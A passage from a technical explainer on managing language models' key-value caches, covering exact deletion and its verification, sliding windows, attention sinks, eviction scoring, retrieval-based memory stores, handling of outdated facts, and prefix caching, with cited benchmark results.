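- **Links between blocks.** If "use the earlier unit" and "12 hours" are in different blocks, the entries for the update can't contain the unit, and the model has to make the connection later. In one of Li's tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a decision depended on two linked facts. It matched the decision from a normal cache 76 percent of the time when both were in the same block and 46 percent when they were in different ones. For unrelated facts, the split cost only 4 points.
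- **Prediction quality.** SMem's perplexity was between 4.7 percent lower and 2.8 percent higher than that of a similar Transformer with learned position signals, depending on the training settings. A Transformer with rotary positions, which many current models use, did 7.4 to 8.5 percent better than SMem.
- **Training from scratch.** Developers can't convert a finished model to SMem, and Wang and Liu trained none larger than about 1.5 billion parameters. Their training code also ran 15 to 24 percent slower than for the Transformer.
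- **Distant facts.** With the training settings that gave the best perplexity, SMem found a fact 31 or more blocks back at most 11 percent of the time on texts four times the training length.

Exact deletion also covers only the block itself. If the model has already repeated the fact in an answer or a summary, that copy remains because it is in another block.

### How to check a deletion

The best reference is a fresh cache made from the same text without the span. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) builds its tests this way, pairing a case in which the system never saw a piece of information with one in which it saw the information and then deleted it. For a withdrawn blood pressure reading, a check could go as follows:

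1. Run prefill on the text without the reading to create the reference.
2. Ask both caches about the current state ("What is the latest blood pressure?"), the past ("What was it at triage?") and something unrelated ("What is the patient's pulse?").
3. Compare the complete answers, including units and whether the model stops properly.
4. Make two copies of the original text that differ only in the withdrawn value, such as 120 and 180, and delete the reading from both. If the answers still differ, information has leaked.
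5. Search any notes, summaries and files that the system wrote while the reading was visible.

Step 4 follows the method that Cai and Cai used with the registers. It can reveal a leak that a direct question would miss, because the deleted value can affect an answer without being stated in it. Comparing the probabilities of the answers as well as their wording makes the check stricter. The check should also include questions whose answers depend indirectly on the reading, such as whether the patient needs treatment.

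Ordinary questions may not be enough to test whether sensitive data has been deleted. Ramesh (2026, *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*) removed individual exchanges from the stored memory of Gemma 3 models. The model he examined most closely disclosed fewer deleted answers than when he told it to forget them, but an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange.

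The three kinds of question reveal different faults. A wrong answer about the current state may mean that the old value still has influence or that the deletion removed something necessary. A changed answer to the unrelated question suggests damage elsewhere in the cache. The right answer about the past depends on whether the goal is an erasure or an update. After an erasure, the model's answer should contain no more information about the withdrawn reading than the reference's answer does. After an update, the answer should match the one the model gave from the original cache, so the comparison must include that cache.

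A match with the reference shows that the deletion worked, but the remaining text may still be faulty. For example, if we delete the record of 12 hours, even a fresh cache contains only "18; use the earlier unit", from which the model cannot infer that the unit is hours.

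## Keeping only part of the cache: windows and eviction

A system may also drop cache entries only to save memory, even when nothing in the text is wrong. The traces that a dropped passage leaves in later entries are then useful, because they may be all that remains of it. The simplest rule keeps only the entries for the most recent tokens. More selective rules score every entry and drop the lowest-scoring ones.

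### How far a sliding window reaches

In a layer with a sliding window of $W$ tokens, each token attends only to itself and the $W-1$ tokens before it. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with a window of 4,096 tokens in all 32 layers. Each layer's cache has 4,096 slots, and the entry for position $i$ goes into slot $i \bmod 4096$, so each new entry overwrites the one from 4,096 positions earlier. The cache stops growing at 512 MiB, while a full cache for 32,768 tokens would need 4 GiB.

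This overwriting depends only on age. A blood pressure reading disappears after 4,096 more tokens even if it is still current, while an outdated reading from 100 tokens ago stays.

Information can travel further than one window because the layers are stacked. With a window of four tokens, token 10 is affected by earlier text as follows:

1. In the first layer, token 10 attends to tokens 7 to 10.
2. In the second layer, it attends to the first layer's outputs for tokens 7 to 10. The output for token 7 already contains information from tokens 4 to 7, so the reach extends to token 4.
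3. In the third layer, the same step extends the reach to token 1.

Each layer adds $W-1$ tokens, so the maximum reach after $L$ layers is

$$R=L\,(W-1)$$

For Mistral 7B, that makes $32\times4{,}095=131{,}040$ tokens. This is the greatest distance at which an earlier token could influence the output, but the model can't necessarily recall text from that far back.

*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* tested whether Mistral 7B could repeat a five-digit number hidden in filler text. The model succeeded in all 72 trials where the number was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it was 4,098 or more tokens away. When the number was just outside the window, the model usually answered with a stock sequence such as 1234567890. With the window switched off and the weights unchanged, it found the number at every tested position in texts of about 8,000 tokens,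 so the window caused the failures. But at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, beyond its context length of 8,192, the model produced only repetitive nonsense without the window, while with the window it still found nearby numbers.

Recall is this short partly because each layer adds its attention output to a token's existing vector, which usually dominates the sum. *LT2* (2026) estimates the effect by assuming that 95 percent of each vector comes from the existing content and 5 percent from attention. Information then keeps at most 5 percent of its strength after crossing one window and at most 0.25 percent after two. Its strength falls below 1 percent at about 1.5 windows, or roughly 6,300 tokens for Mistral, and adding layers doesn't extend that distance. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* also concludes that the useful range is on the order of one window regardless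 of depth. Because the 95 percent is an assumption and a trained model may amplify a faint signal, only experiments can show how much information survives.

### What survives in a rolling cache

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, gave five trained models a rolling cache of 512 tokens. Each new token pushed out the oldest entry, and the program never recomputed the remaining entries. The test text contained a secret code, then filler, then a question about the code. They compared the model's scores for four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

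All five models always answered correctly when the last step could still read the code's entry. The table shows the results one token later, when the entry was gone, and eight tokens after that. The last column comes from a version with a longer sentence introducing the code.

| Model | Windows in its own design | Entry just gone | Eight tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | No | 32% | Near chance |
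| Qwen2.5 3B | No | 47% | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 82% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 97% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Yes | 100% | 96% |

The cache entries for the filler after the code evidently held enough information to identify the code. When the program instead recomputed the entries for the last 512 tokens from their text alone, the models did no better than chance.

Keeping the old entries also helped when the cache still held the code but had lost part of its introduction. Across the five models, accuracy averaged 96 percent with the rolling cache and 40 percent after recomputation. The model had computed the code's entry while the introduction was still in the cache, so the entry marked the code as the answer. A program that trims a long conversation should therefore keep the existing entries, unless the part it removes is wrong or outdated.

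A third test covered longer distances. The text announced that the code would follow a certain marker, and both appeared later. The code was 32 to 256 tokens outside the window when the question came. When the filler between the announcement and the marker was shorter than the window, Muse Glimmer averaged 95 percent and Mistral 54 percent. When the filler was 512 tokens or longer, they averaged 63 and 40 percent, and the other three models stayed close to chance.

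Mistral's 97 percent just past the edge doesn't necessarily conflict with its complete failure to repeat the five-digit number. Picking one of four answers takes far less information than writing out five digits, and the two tests used different versions of Mistral and different window sizes.

The two best models were the ones designed with windows, which may have taught them to pass information along. But they were also trained differently from the others, and Muse Glimmer is by far the largest, so the comparison can't establish the cause. DeLise and Cromelin suggest training matched models with and without a rolling cache.

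### Why the first tokens have to stay

Putting a window on a model that was trained with full attention can ruin its output as soon as the first few tokens leave the cache. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) limited Llama 2 13B's cache to 1,024 tokens and measured its perplexity on a book. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

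They call these first tokens *attention sinks*. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head must distribute all its attention even when no token is relevant. The first tokens can receive this excess attention because every later token can attend to them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites earlier work on a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention, and 83 percent in one layer.

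*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that a sink's value vector is close to zero, so attention to it adds almost nothing to the output. Suppose a head gives 80 percent of its weight to the first token, which has a value of 0, and 20 percent to other tokens whose values average 125, so the output is 25. If the first token is evicted from the cache, the softmax spreads its weight over the others, and the output jumps to 125. Similar jumps in many heads give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training.

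Besides absorbing spare attention weight, sinks may keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025).

An already trained model can be fixed by keeping the first four tokens permanently and using the rest of the cache as a window of recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues also numbered tokens by their position in the cache instead of the text, so the distances between them never exceeded those in the training data. Their models then ran stably over 4 million tokens, up to 22 times faster than with a window rebuilt for each new token. But the models could still use only the text in the cache, a limit that stable perplexity doesn't reveal.

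Developers can also deal with sinks in training. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with a special token at the start of every text, and that token was the only sink it needed to remain stable. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried a learned sink but left it out because some heads kept using the first real token anyway. Another approach adds a gate that lets a head output nothing. Rizwan and colleagues cite work in which a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, but they couldn't reproduce this in their own models, which had only about a million parameters.

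### Mixing window layers with full attention

Current designs often use windows in most layers and full attention in the rest. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Muse Glimmer has three layers with a window of 2,048 tokens followed by one with full attention, and repeats this pattern 13 times for a total of 52 layers. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache holds

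$$13\times128{,}000+39\times2{,}048=1{,}743{,}872$$

entries, compared with 6,656,000 if all 52 layers had full attention. That is a saving of 74 percent. The saving can never exceed 75 percent, however, because the 13 full-attention layers keep growing with the text.

The full-attention layers can look up a distant fact directly, without passing it along from window to window. They also help the window layers above them. After a full-attention layer, the vector of a recent token can contain information from anywhere earlier in the text, and a window layer can then read it there. (In the rolling-cache tests, DeLise and Cromelin limited Muse Glimmer's full-attention layers to 512 tokens as well, so the results don't reflect its normal recall.)

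OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B alternates full-attention layers with layers that have a window of only 128 tokens. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) explains that converting all of a model's full-attention layers to windowed attention typically causes a serious loss of quality. Its method therefore scores the layers on long texts to find those that can work with a window of 8,192 tokens.

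*InfiX-V1* (2026) used the same three-to-one mix as Muse Glimmer and found that it lowered quality even with an attention sink. Giving the window layers more key-value heads brought quality close to that of a model with full attention in every layer. The extra heads make each cache entry larger, but a window layer keeps a fixed number of entries, so the added memory is small and does not grow with the length of the text.

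Old values can still interfere in a mixed model, because its full-attention layers never drop them.

### Scoring entries by importance

Eviction by importance keeps entries from anywhere in the text if they seem useful. Two older methods score an entry by the attention it receives:

- **H2O** (2023) adds up the attention from all tokens during prefill.
- **SnapKV** (2024) counts only the attention from the last tokens of the prompt, which often contain the question. It also keeps some neighbours of high-scoring entries.

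H2O scores each cache entry by the total attention it has received. Early entries tend to score higher because more tokens have had a chance to attend to them, so an outdated reading can outrank the latest one.

Attention alone doesn't show how much the output would change without an entry. Newer methods estimate that change, and Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, write it as

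$$\Delta o_i=\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(v_i-o)$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight of entry $i$, $v_i$ its value and $o$ the output with all entries present. The fraction accounts for the remaining weights growing so that they add up to 1 again. Their method, LORE-KV, passes $\Delta o_i$ through the layer's output matrix and uses the squared length of the result as the score.

Suppose a cache has five entries with single numbers as values, and we must drop one. The output with all five is

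$$0.40\times0+0.25\times10+0.05\times60+0.20\times9+0.10\times12=8.5$$

Leaving out the output matrix, one scoring step gives:

| Entry | Attention weight | Value | Output without it | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first token) | 0.40 | 0 | 14.17 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10 | 8.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 60 | 5.79 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 9 | 8.38 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 12 | 8.11 | 0.15 |

Ranking entries by attention weight would drop entry 3, which has the smallest weight, but its value is so unusual that losing it changes the output from 8.5 to 5.79. Ranking them by how much their removal changes the output would drop entry 4 instead, whose value is close to the average, so the output hardly changes. Removing the first token changes the output most, even though its value is 0, because the weights of all the other entries rise.

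LORE-KV's more important change is to the queries it uses to score cache entries. Before evicting anything, the model writes several short trial continuations of the prompt. The method scores the entries with queries from these continuations and from the end of the prompt, then discards the continuations. With a 128-token cache, a single continuation raised Mistral 7B's average on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, from 35.9 to 39.8, and several raised it to 40.3. The deletion formula contributed only a minor improvement.

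On the same tasks, the full cache scored 42.5 and H2O scored 34.4. Keeping only the first and latest tokens scored 27.6, even though it keeps perplexity stable. AnDPro, the strongest earlier method tested on all cache sizes, scored 39.0. On RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks, LORE-KV's lead over AnDPro grew from 3 points at 16,000 tokens to almost 12 at 128,000. With a cache of 1,024 tokens, the lead was small. LORE-KV took 1.5 to 2.8 times as long per prompt as AnDPro. It also can't restore an entry after evicting it.

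### Why copying breaks off abruptly

An average score can hide severe failures on particular tasks, such as copying a long identifier. *KVFetch* (Dong, 2026) tested eviction by having Qwen2.5-7B copy random identifiers from texts of about 16,000 tokens. With the full cache, the model copied 99 percent of them correctly. When SnapKV and a newer scoring method together chose 20 percent of the entries to keep, it copied 0.8 percent correctly.

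The model usually found the identifier and began copying it correctly. On average, it wrote 10.8 correct tokens before its first mistake, compared with 31.3 with the full cache and 5.4 with H2O. The start of an identifier gets a high score because it is next to the words the question asks about. The digits in the middle have no meaning of their own and get little attention until the model has to copy them, so the method evicts them. When the model reaches a missing digit, it has nothing to copy, and the rest of the answer fails.

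Exact copying therefore needs almost every token of the string. If each of 31 tokens had an independent 90 percent chance of staying in the cache, all of them would survive only 4 percent of the time ($0.9^{31}\approx0.04$). At 99 percent each, all of them would survive 73 percent of the time. Raising the share of entries kept to 40 percent didn't help much in Dong's tests. The model still copied only 3.2 percent of identifiers, because the extra space went to other entries.

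KVFetch moves strings of rare tokens, such as random digits, to a small 4-bit side store instead of deleting them. When the model's attention advances through the text in small steps, as it does during copying, KVFetch loads the next eight entries. This raised the score from 0.8 to 78.4 percent and added memory equal to only 0.36 percent of the full cache. KVFetch works only if the eviction method has kept the start of the string, because otherwise the model never starts copying.

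### Choosing before the question is known

All these methods evict entries before the user asks any later questions. If a prompt contains a patient's record and ends with a question about blood pressure, SnapKV uses that question to score the entries. The pulse readings get little attention, so SnapKV may evict them. If it does, the model can't look them up when the user asks about the pulse in the next message. Trial continuations don't solve this, because they only predict the answer to the current prompt.

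A window has the same weakness, since a question about an old fact may come when the fact is no longer in the window. If later questions are hard to predict, the system should keep the original text outside the model so that it can supply the missing part again.

### How to test an eviction policy

In a common test, a model must retrieve one fact hidden in a long text. Rizwan and colleagues point out that strong models already get nearly everything right on such tests. The test is also easy for an eviction method, because the fact stands out from the filler. Dong's results for Qwen2.5-7B show that the test reveals little.

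| Task | Full cache | 20% of entries | 20% with KVFetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one hidden fact | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Copy one long identifier | 99% | 0.8% | 78% |
| Give several values for one label | 92% | 39% | 47% |
| Pick one fact among many similar ones | 57% | 7% | 8% |
| The same, in a harder version | 43% | 2% | 3% |

Even these figures may be too favourable for real use, because the question was already in the prompt when the methods scored the entries. A better test covers exact copying, many facts and late questions:

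1. Run every prompt with the full cache as well. The model may fail without any eviction, as it often did on the last two tasks in the table.
2. Hide identifiers of at least 30 tokens and require an exact copy. Record where the first mistake occurs, because a correct beginning followed by a sudden error points to missing entries.
3. Include dozens of similar labels, each with its own value, and update some of them. Check that the policy keeps the latest value and doesn't just keep an older one that received more attention.
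4. Evict entries before adding any question. Then make several copies of the reduced cache and ask each one about a different part of the text.
5. For a model with windows, place facts just inside and just outside the window, and ask for the full answer instead of offering a choice.

For an agent that works over many turns, the late questions should come after several more rounds of eviction, because a fact that survives the first round may still disappear in a later one.

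## Looking up past material when it is needed

Once a system evicts a cache entry, it cannot recover that entry, even if a later question depends on it. The system can avoid this loss by moving old material to a larger store and fetching the relevant part when a question arrives. The store can hold text, which the model has to read again, or the keys and values that the model computed when it first read the text.

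### Searching text and adding it to the prompt

Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, also works with a finished model, because the retrieved text is ordinary input. Suppose an assistant has months of patient notes and a doctor asks for the latest blood pressure:

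1. In advance, a program splits the notes into passages and computes an embedding for each, a vector that represents its meaning.
2. When the question arrives, the program computes its embedding too and finds the passages whose embeddings are most similar. (Some systems count shared words instead, usually with a formula called BM25.)
3. It copies the text of the best matches into the prompt.
4. The model runs prefill on the passages and the question, then answers.

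The program reuses the stored text and embeddings, but the model computes the passages' keys and values again, even if it has read them before. The model also reads each passage without the text that originally surrounded it. If a note contains "it has come down since this morning", the model may not be able to tell what "it" refers to.

### Searching the stored keys and values

Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Memorizing Transformers*, let one layer of a Transformer search the keys and values of earlier text. For each query, the layer finds the 32 best-matching stored keys and attends to their values. A learned gate $g$ between 0 and 1 then mixes the result with ordinary attention to the recent text:

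$$o=g\,o_{\text{stored}}+(1-g)\,o_{\text{recent}}$$

Performance improved steadily as the memory grew to 262,000 tokens, and the model could use functions and theorems defined earlier in the text. The memory only adds pairs, dropping the oldest when it is full. *ATTENDRE* (Yang and Hua, 2024) instead drops the pairs that have received the least attention. On a reading test, its memory of 128 entries did as well as a memory of 2,048 entries that dropped the oldest.

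Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMem*, apply the idea to finished models that work as agents, reading files and running tools over many steps. KVMem divides the history into blocks of 32 tokens and moves them between GPU memory, main memory and disk. For each block, it also stores the average key of every attention layer and key-value head, after removing the rotation that encodes position. A new question then goes through these steps:

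1. The model runs prefill on the question, which produces query vectors.
2. KVMem compares these with the average keys and gives each block $b$ a score:

$$R_b=\sum_m \operatorname*{mean}_{l,h}\;\operatorname{softmax}_b\!\left(\frac{q_{l,m,h}\cdot \bar k_{l,b,h}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $m$ indexes the question's tokens, $l$ the layers and $h$ the heads. The dimension of a key is $d$, and the softmax is over all the candidate blocks.

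3. It always keeps the first and the most recent blocks, and fills the remaining space with the highest-scoring others.
4. It loads the chosen blocks in their original order and rotates their keys to fit their new positions. The values stay as they were.
5. The model runs prefill on the question again, this time with the chosen blocks visible, and then answers.

The model therefore reads the question twice but none of the old text. On chat histories of about 110,000 tokens, KVMem had to process about 80 new tokens per question and took 0.48 seconds to prepare for an answer. A system that combined a summary with retrieved text had to process 31,000 tokens and took 10.6 seconds, not counting the time to write the summary.

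| | Looking up text | Looking up keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Computed again | Keys and values of all retrieved text | Only the positions of the retrieved keys |
| Context in which the model read the passage | The new prompt | The original text |
| Storage for a million tokens | About 4 MB as plain text, plus embeddings | 34 GiB for Qwen3.6-27B at 8 bits |
| Works through a provider's interface | Yes | No, it needs control of the cache |

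Averaging a block's keys can hide a relevant token, because a query's score with the average key equals its average score with the individual keys. If one of 32 keys scores 10 and the others score 0, the block scores about 0.3 and ranks below a block whose keys all score 1. Smaller blocks reduce the problem but make the index larger.

Reused entries also keep traces of the text that preceded them. These traces can supply missing context, as in a rolling cache, or carry over an error from a passage that is no longer visible. In a hybrid model such as Qwen3.6-27B, KVMem can look up entries only for the full-attention layers. The fixed-size state of the other layers continues as usual.

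### How KVMem compares with summaries

Compaction, the usual way to handle a history that has grown too long, replaces it with a summary. Chai and colleagues compared KVMem with compaction on fixed histories, using Qwen3.6-27B. In each row, all methods except the full history had the same amount of visible context.

| Test and length | Full history | Summary | Summary and retrieved text | KVMem |
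|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat questions, about 115,000 tokens | 86.6% | 45.6% | 86.2% | 85.6% |
| Agent tasks, up to 256,000 | 59.5% | 15.8% | 47.5% | 60.9% |
| Agent tasks, 512,000 | Too long | 22.5% | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Agent tasks, 1 million | Too long | 32.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% |

Both forms of lookup recovered far more than the summary alone. KVMem was not consistently more accurate than retrieved text, but it was at least 11 times faster in every test.

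They also had agents based on Qwen3.8-27B attempt 16 long software tasks, four times each. With KVMem, 31 of the 64 runs succeeded (48.4 percent), against 28 of 64 (43.8 percent) with compaction alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The time savings were clearer. Prefill took 95 seconds per task instead of 212, and the whole task took 46 minutes instead of 53.

On a laptop with 24 GB of GPU memory, KVMem could search a history of a million tokens, with 80,000 visible at a time, and generated about 50 tokens per second. On a server, a history of 10 million tokens took up 324 GiB of disk, and finding and loading the blocks took 1.3 seconds.

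### Why a search returns outdated values

Lookup restores access to old material but doesn't revise it. If the notes give blood pressures of 120, 128 and 125, a search for the latest reading matches all three passages about equally well. KVMem has the same problem because it records where each block belongs in the text but not the facts it contains, so it can't detect when one block makes another obsolete.

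Similarity can't identify an update either. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared the embeddings of pairs of statements. Contradictions averaged a similarity of 0.81 and rephrased duplicates 0.80, since changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested searches on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. An outdated value ranked first for 53 percent of the questions.

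Yadav then tested how often such a search leads to a wrong answer. A model with 7 billion parameters had to answer from a store that contained an old and a new version of each fact. Yadav's system, MemStrata, retired the old version before the search. The table shows how often the model gave the old value when it was not allowed to decline to answer.

| What had changed | Plain retrieval | Old versions retired |
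|---|---|---|
| Names and locations in code | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 35% | 0% |
| Package versions | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 35% | 0% |

When the model was allowed to decline, plain retrieval produced fewer old values, but only 20 to 43 percent of the answers were correct. Each row covers only 20 or 30 questions. The two versions of a fact were also identical except for the value and carried no dates, so the model had to guess. (With package versions, it could guess that the higher number was newer.)

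Murshed's results show that dates in the prompt can largely prevent this error, although Yadav says retrieval "cannot avoid [it] by construction". Murshed compared two stores that returned the same current statement first for every question. One had overwritten the old versions, while the other still returned them lower in the list.

| Model | Dates shown | Old versions overwritten | Old versions kept |
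|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 98.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | No | 97.9% | 68.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 97.2% | 95.7% |

Adding a date to every retrieved statement is therefore the simplest remedy to try first, provided the dates are reliable and the search has found the latest version. Using the dates only to sort the results is riskier. Sorting the top two results by date raised the share of searches with a current value in first place from 46 to 93 percent, but lowered the accuracy of Qwen's answers from 56 to 33 percent. When Murshed reversed the order of the statements in the prompt, sorting improved the answers instead. Perhaps the model treats later text as newer.

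### When retrieving more makes answers worse

A larger retrieval budget makes the latest statement more likely to reach the model, but the model may still not use it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) searched a history of 455 numbered statements and told Qwen2.5-7B that higher numbers replace lower ones. The model answered 45 percent of 100 questions correctly with a budget of 64 tokens (about four statements) and 32 percent with 512 tokens (about 34 statements), although the latest statement was present every time. In a longer history, accuracy fell from 69 to 58 percent.

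In the shorter history, the search had already found the outdated statement at the smallest budget, so the further decline came from adding other statements. To measure the effect of the outdated statement itself, Poikarayil and colleagues gave two models the latest statement and three unrelated ones, and both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the models answered with the outdated value.

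Part of this effect may come from what the models learned in training, because the updates were invented and the old values often matched real facts. One update, for example, credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd instead of Pierre Beaumarchais. Larger reasoning models may also be less affected, since GPT-5 found the current record among 256 old ones in the tests by Guo and colleagues. But with a small model, fetching more passages as a precaution can make its answers worse.

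### What to store

A store can contain the original text or short facts a model has extracted from it. Facts are easier to update and take fewer tokens to read, but anything left out during extraction can't be found later. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), extraction reduced conversations of about 101,600 tokens to an average of 2,909. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, checked stored facts against the script behind a set of synthetic conversations. Questions that depended on badly recorded facts failed 24 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when the facts were recorded cleanly.

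Merging similar facts to save space can also remove necessary details. Yadav's system answered questions about unchanging project facts with 62 percent accuracy when it merged similar facts and 82 percent when it kept them separate. The more accurate version stores a structured form of each fact to detect updates but gives the model the original sentence.

### How to recognize a replacement

A program has to recognize that a new statement is about the same thing as a stored fact before it can replace that fact. MemStrata divides each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "patient 12", "blood pressure" and "125". If an active entry has the same subject and relation but a different value, the new entry replaces it, so no model has to judge whether the statements conflict. The weak point is extracting these three parts, which worked for about 97 percent of the simple test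 sentences but only about 44 percent of messier ones.

*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which each fact belongs to a named slot. The program ignores capitalization and any spaces at the start or end of a slot's name, but it would still treat "BP" and "blood pressure" as two slots, each with its own current value.

People's names cause the same trouble. Murshed tested several matching methods on statements that always used the full name, then on statements that used a short form after the first mention. The table shows how often the search ranked a current value first.

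| How the program matches statements | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similar embeddings | 86% | 51% |
| Exact full name | 97% | 17% |
| Similar spelling to a name on a list | 97% | 71% |
| The same, also applied to the question | 99% | 83% |
| Perfect matching of statements | 98% | 83% |

Exact matching looks nearly perfect when names are always written the same way but does worse when they vary, so a test should use names the way the real notes do. Matching the name in the question against the same list takes little work and helps the search find the right entries.

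Other systems use a model to decide whether one fact should replace another. *MEMOIR* (2026) considers a pair of facts only if their similarity is at least 0.85 and a word-based check finds signs of a conflict. It then asks a model three differently worded questions, and at least two of the answers must favour replacement. This guards against hasty replacements but may miss many that should be made. In Yadav's set, at least half of the contradictory pairs had a similarity below 0.85, although scores can differ between embedding models.

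If a program fails to match a new fact to the stored one it replaces, both stay active, and if it makes a false match, it removes a fact that still holds. For example, a program that stores a passing cold and a permanent allergy under "health problem" could let the cold replace the allergy. Murshed tested ERASE, in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With GLM-4.6, 98 percent of the answers were correct. Qwen2.5 14B also deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and for 13 percent of the facts, the search no longer returned any version.

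### Whether to keep the old value

Overwriting saves space and keeps old values out of the prompt, but a false match can't be undone and questions about the past can't be answered. Many stores therefore keep the old entry and mark it as replaced. *LEDGER* (2026) distinguishes this from deletion by excluding replaced values only from current answers, so they can still be used for questions about an earlier date, and excluding deleted values from both.

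To answer some questions about the past, a memory store needs both the time when a value was true and the time when it was recorded. Suppose a nurse records a blood pressure of 128 at 14:00 and corrects it to 125 at 16:00. The correct reading for 14:00 was 125, but a doctor who checked the record at 15:00 saw 128. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) gives every version of a value a start and an end for both kinds of time. An update closes the old version's recording interval and adds a new version. Even the delete command only closes intervals, so the data remains available for audits but isn't erased.

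Marking an entry as replaced has no effect if the search ignores the mark. Murshed found this problem in Graphiti, a widely cited memory system that stores facts as links in a graph. Graphiti correctly retired old facts in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search still returned them and put a current value first for only 35 percent of the questions. When Murshed ranked valid entries first, the figure rose to 83 percent. On more natural material, *Knowing the Store* (2026) could recover only 2 of 10 replacements from Graphiti's records, or 5 with a slightly looser matching threshold. Graphiti can retire a link only if both the old link and the new one have a validity time, and about a tenth of the links had none.

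Showing replaced entries to the model can lead it to answer with the old values. In Spencer's test, this gave 72 correct answers out of 81, compared with 79 when each fact's history was written into its text. A safer design leaves replaced entries out of the prompt unless the question is about the past.

A software update can also change these rules. Version 0.1.118 of Mem0, another memory system, had a step that decided whether a new fact updated an old one. Murshed found no such step in version 2.0.11.

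### Facts spread over many passages

Rules for replacement depend on the current value being written down somewhere. In the three-box example, Box R ends up with the toy, but this is not written in any event. A search for "Box R" finds the starting contents and both swaps with Box S, but it can miss the swap between S and T in the middle. A model given only those passages would conclude that Box R holds the rabbit again.

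Ordinary documents can also spread the evidence over several places. *LongR* (2026) trained a model to consult evidence within a long text as it reasons. On LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long texts, the model did better than simple retrieval and two models that search repeatedly. The paper notes that passages similar to the question may lack the context needed to connect the evidence. Repeated searches can help, but a poor query or a missed passage affects all the reasoning that follows. Because the LongR model was also specially trained, its lead doesn't show how much of the gap was due to retrieval alone.

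### Sending the whole history instead

A system can skip the search and send the model the whole history if it fits in the context window. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared this with using Mem0 to extract and retrieve facts, and used GPT-5-mini to answer in both cases.

| Test | Full history | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval: long chat histories | 82.4% | 49.0% |
| LoCoMo: shorter conversations | 92.9% | 57.7% |
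| PersonaMem v2: users' personal details | 69.8% | 62.5% |

Lookup doesn't have to lose as much as the large gap on LongMemEval implies. On the same kind of histories, Chai and colleagues got 86.2 percent with retrieved text and a summary, almost the same as with the full history. Their system retrieved original text and had room for 32,000 tokens, while Mem0 supplied about 1,000 tokens of extracted facts. The models also differed, but the comparison suggests that the loss came largely from extracting and retrieving too little.

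Sending the full history costs more than using a memory system when users ask many questions. With a history of 100,000 tokens and a 90 percent discount for cached input, the memory system became cheaper after about ten turns and was 26 percent cheaper after 20. A full history also contains every old value, so the model must be able to pick out the latest one. On LongMemEval, GPT-OSS-120B got only 48 percent right with the full history, about the same as GPT-5-mini with extracted facts.

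The best choice can change as the history grows. With three weeks of messages, Spencer found that reading the full history matched or beat every memory system tested. After nine weeks, the best memory system combined an unlimited store with a short, regularly edited overview, and it read about half as much text per question as the full-history approach. Whether it was also more accurate than that approach depended on which model graded the answers. In an earlier three-week comparison, a simpler system with only a limited overview had led the memory systems, but by week nine its recall of the earliest facts had fallen from 96 to 72 percent. A trial of a few weeks may therefore favour a memory system that later loses facts it needs.

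## Saving caches, notes and summaries between calls

Sending a full history with every request is practical mainly because servers save the KV cache of one request and load it for the next. A system can also carry forward a summary of the history or notes that the model writes while it works.

### When a saved cache can be reused

Because of the causal mask, if a saved text $x$ and a new text $y$ begin with the same tokens, the saved entries for those tokens are the ones a fresh prefill would produce. The number of usable entries is

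$$p=\max\{\,j : x_i=y_i \text{ for all } i\le j\,\}$$

and the model only has to process the tokens after position $p$. Engineers call this *prefix caching*.

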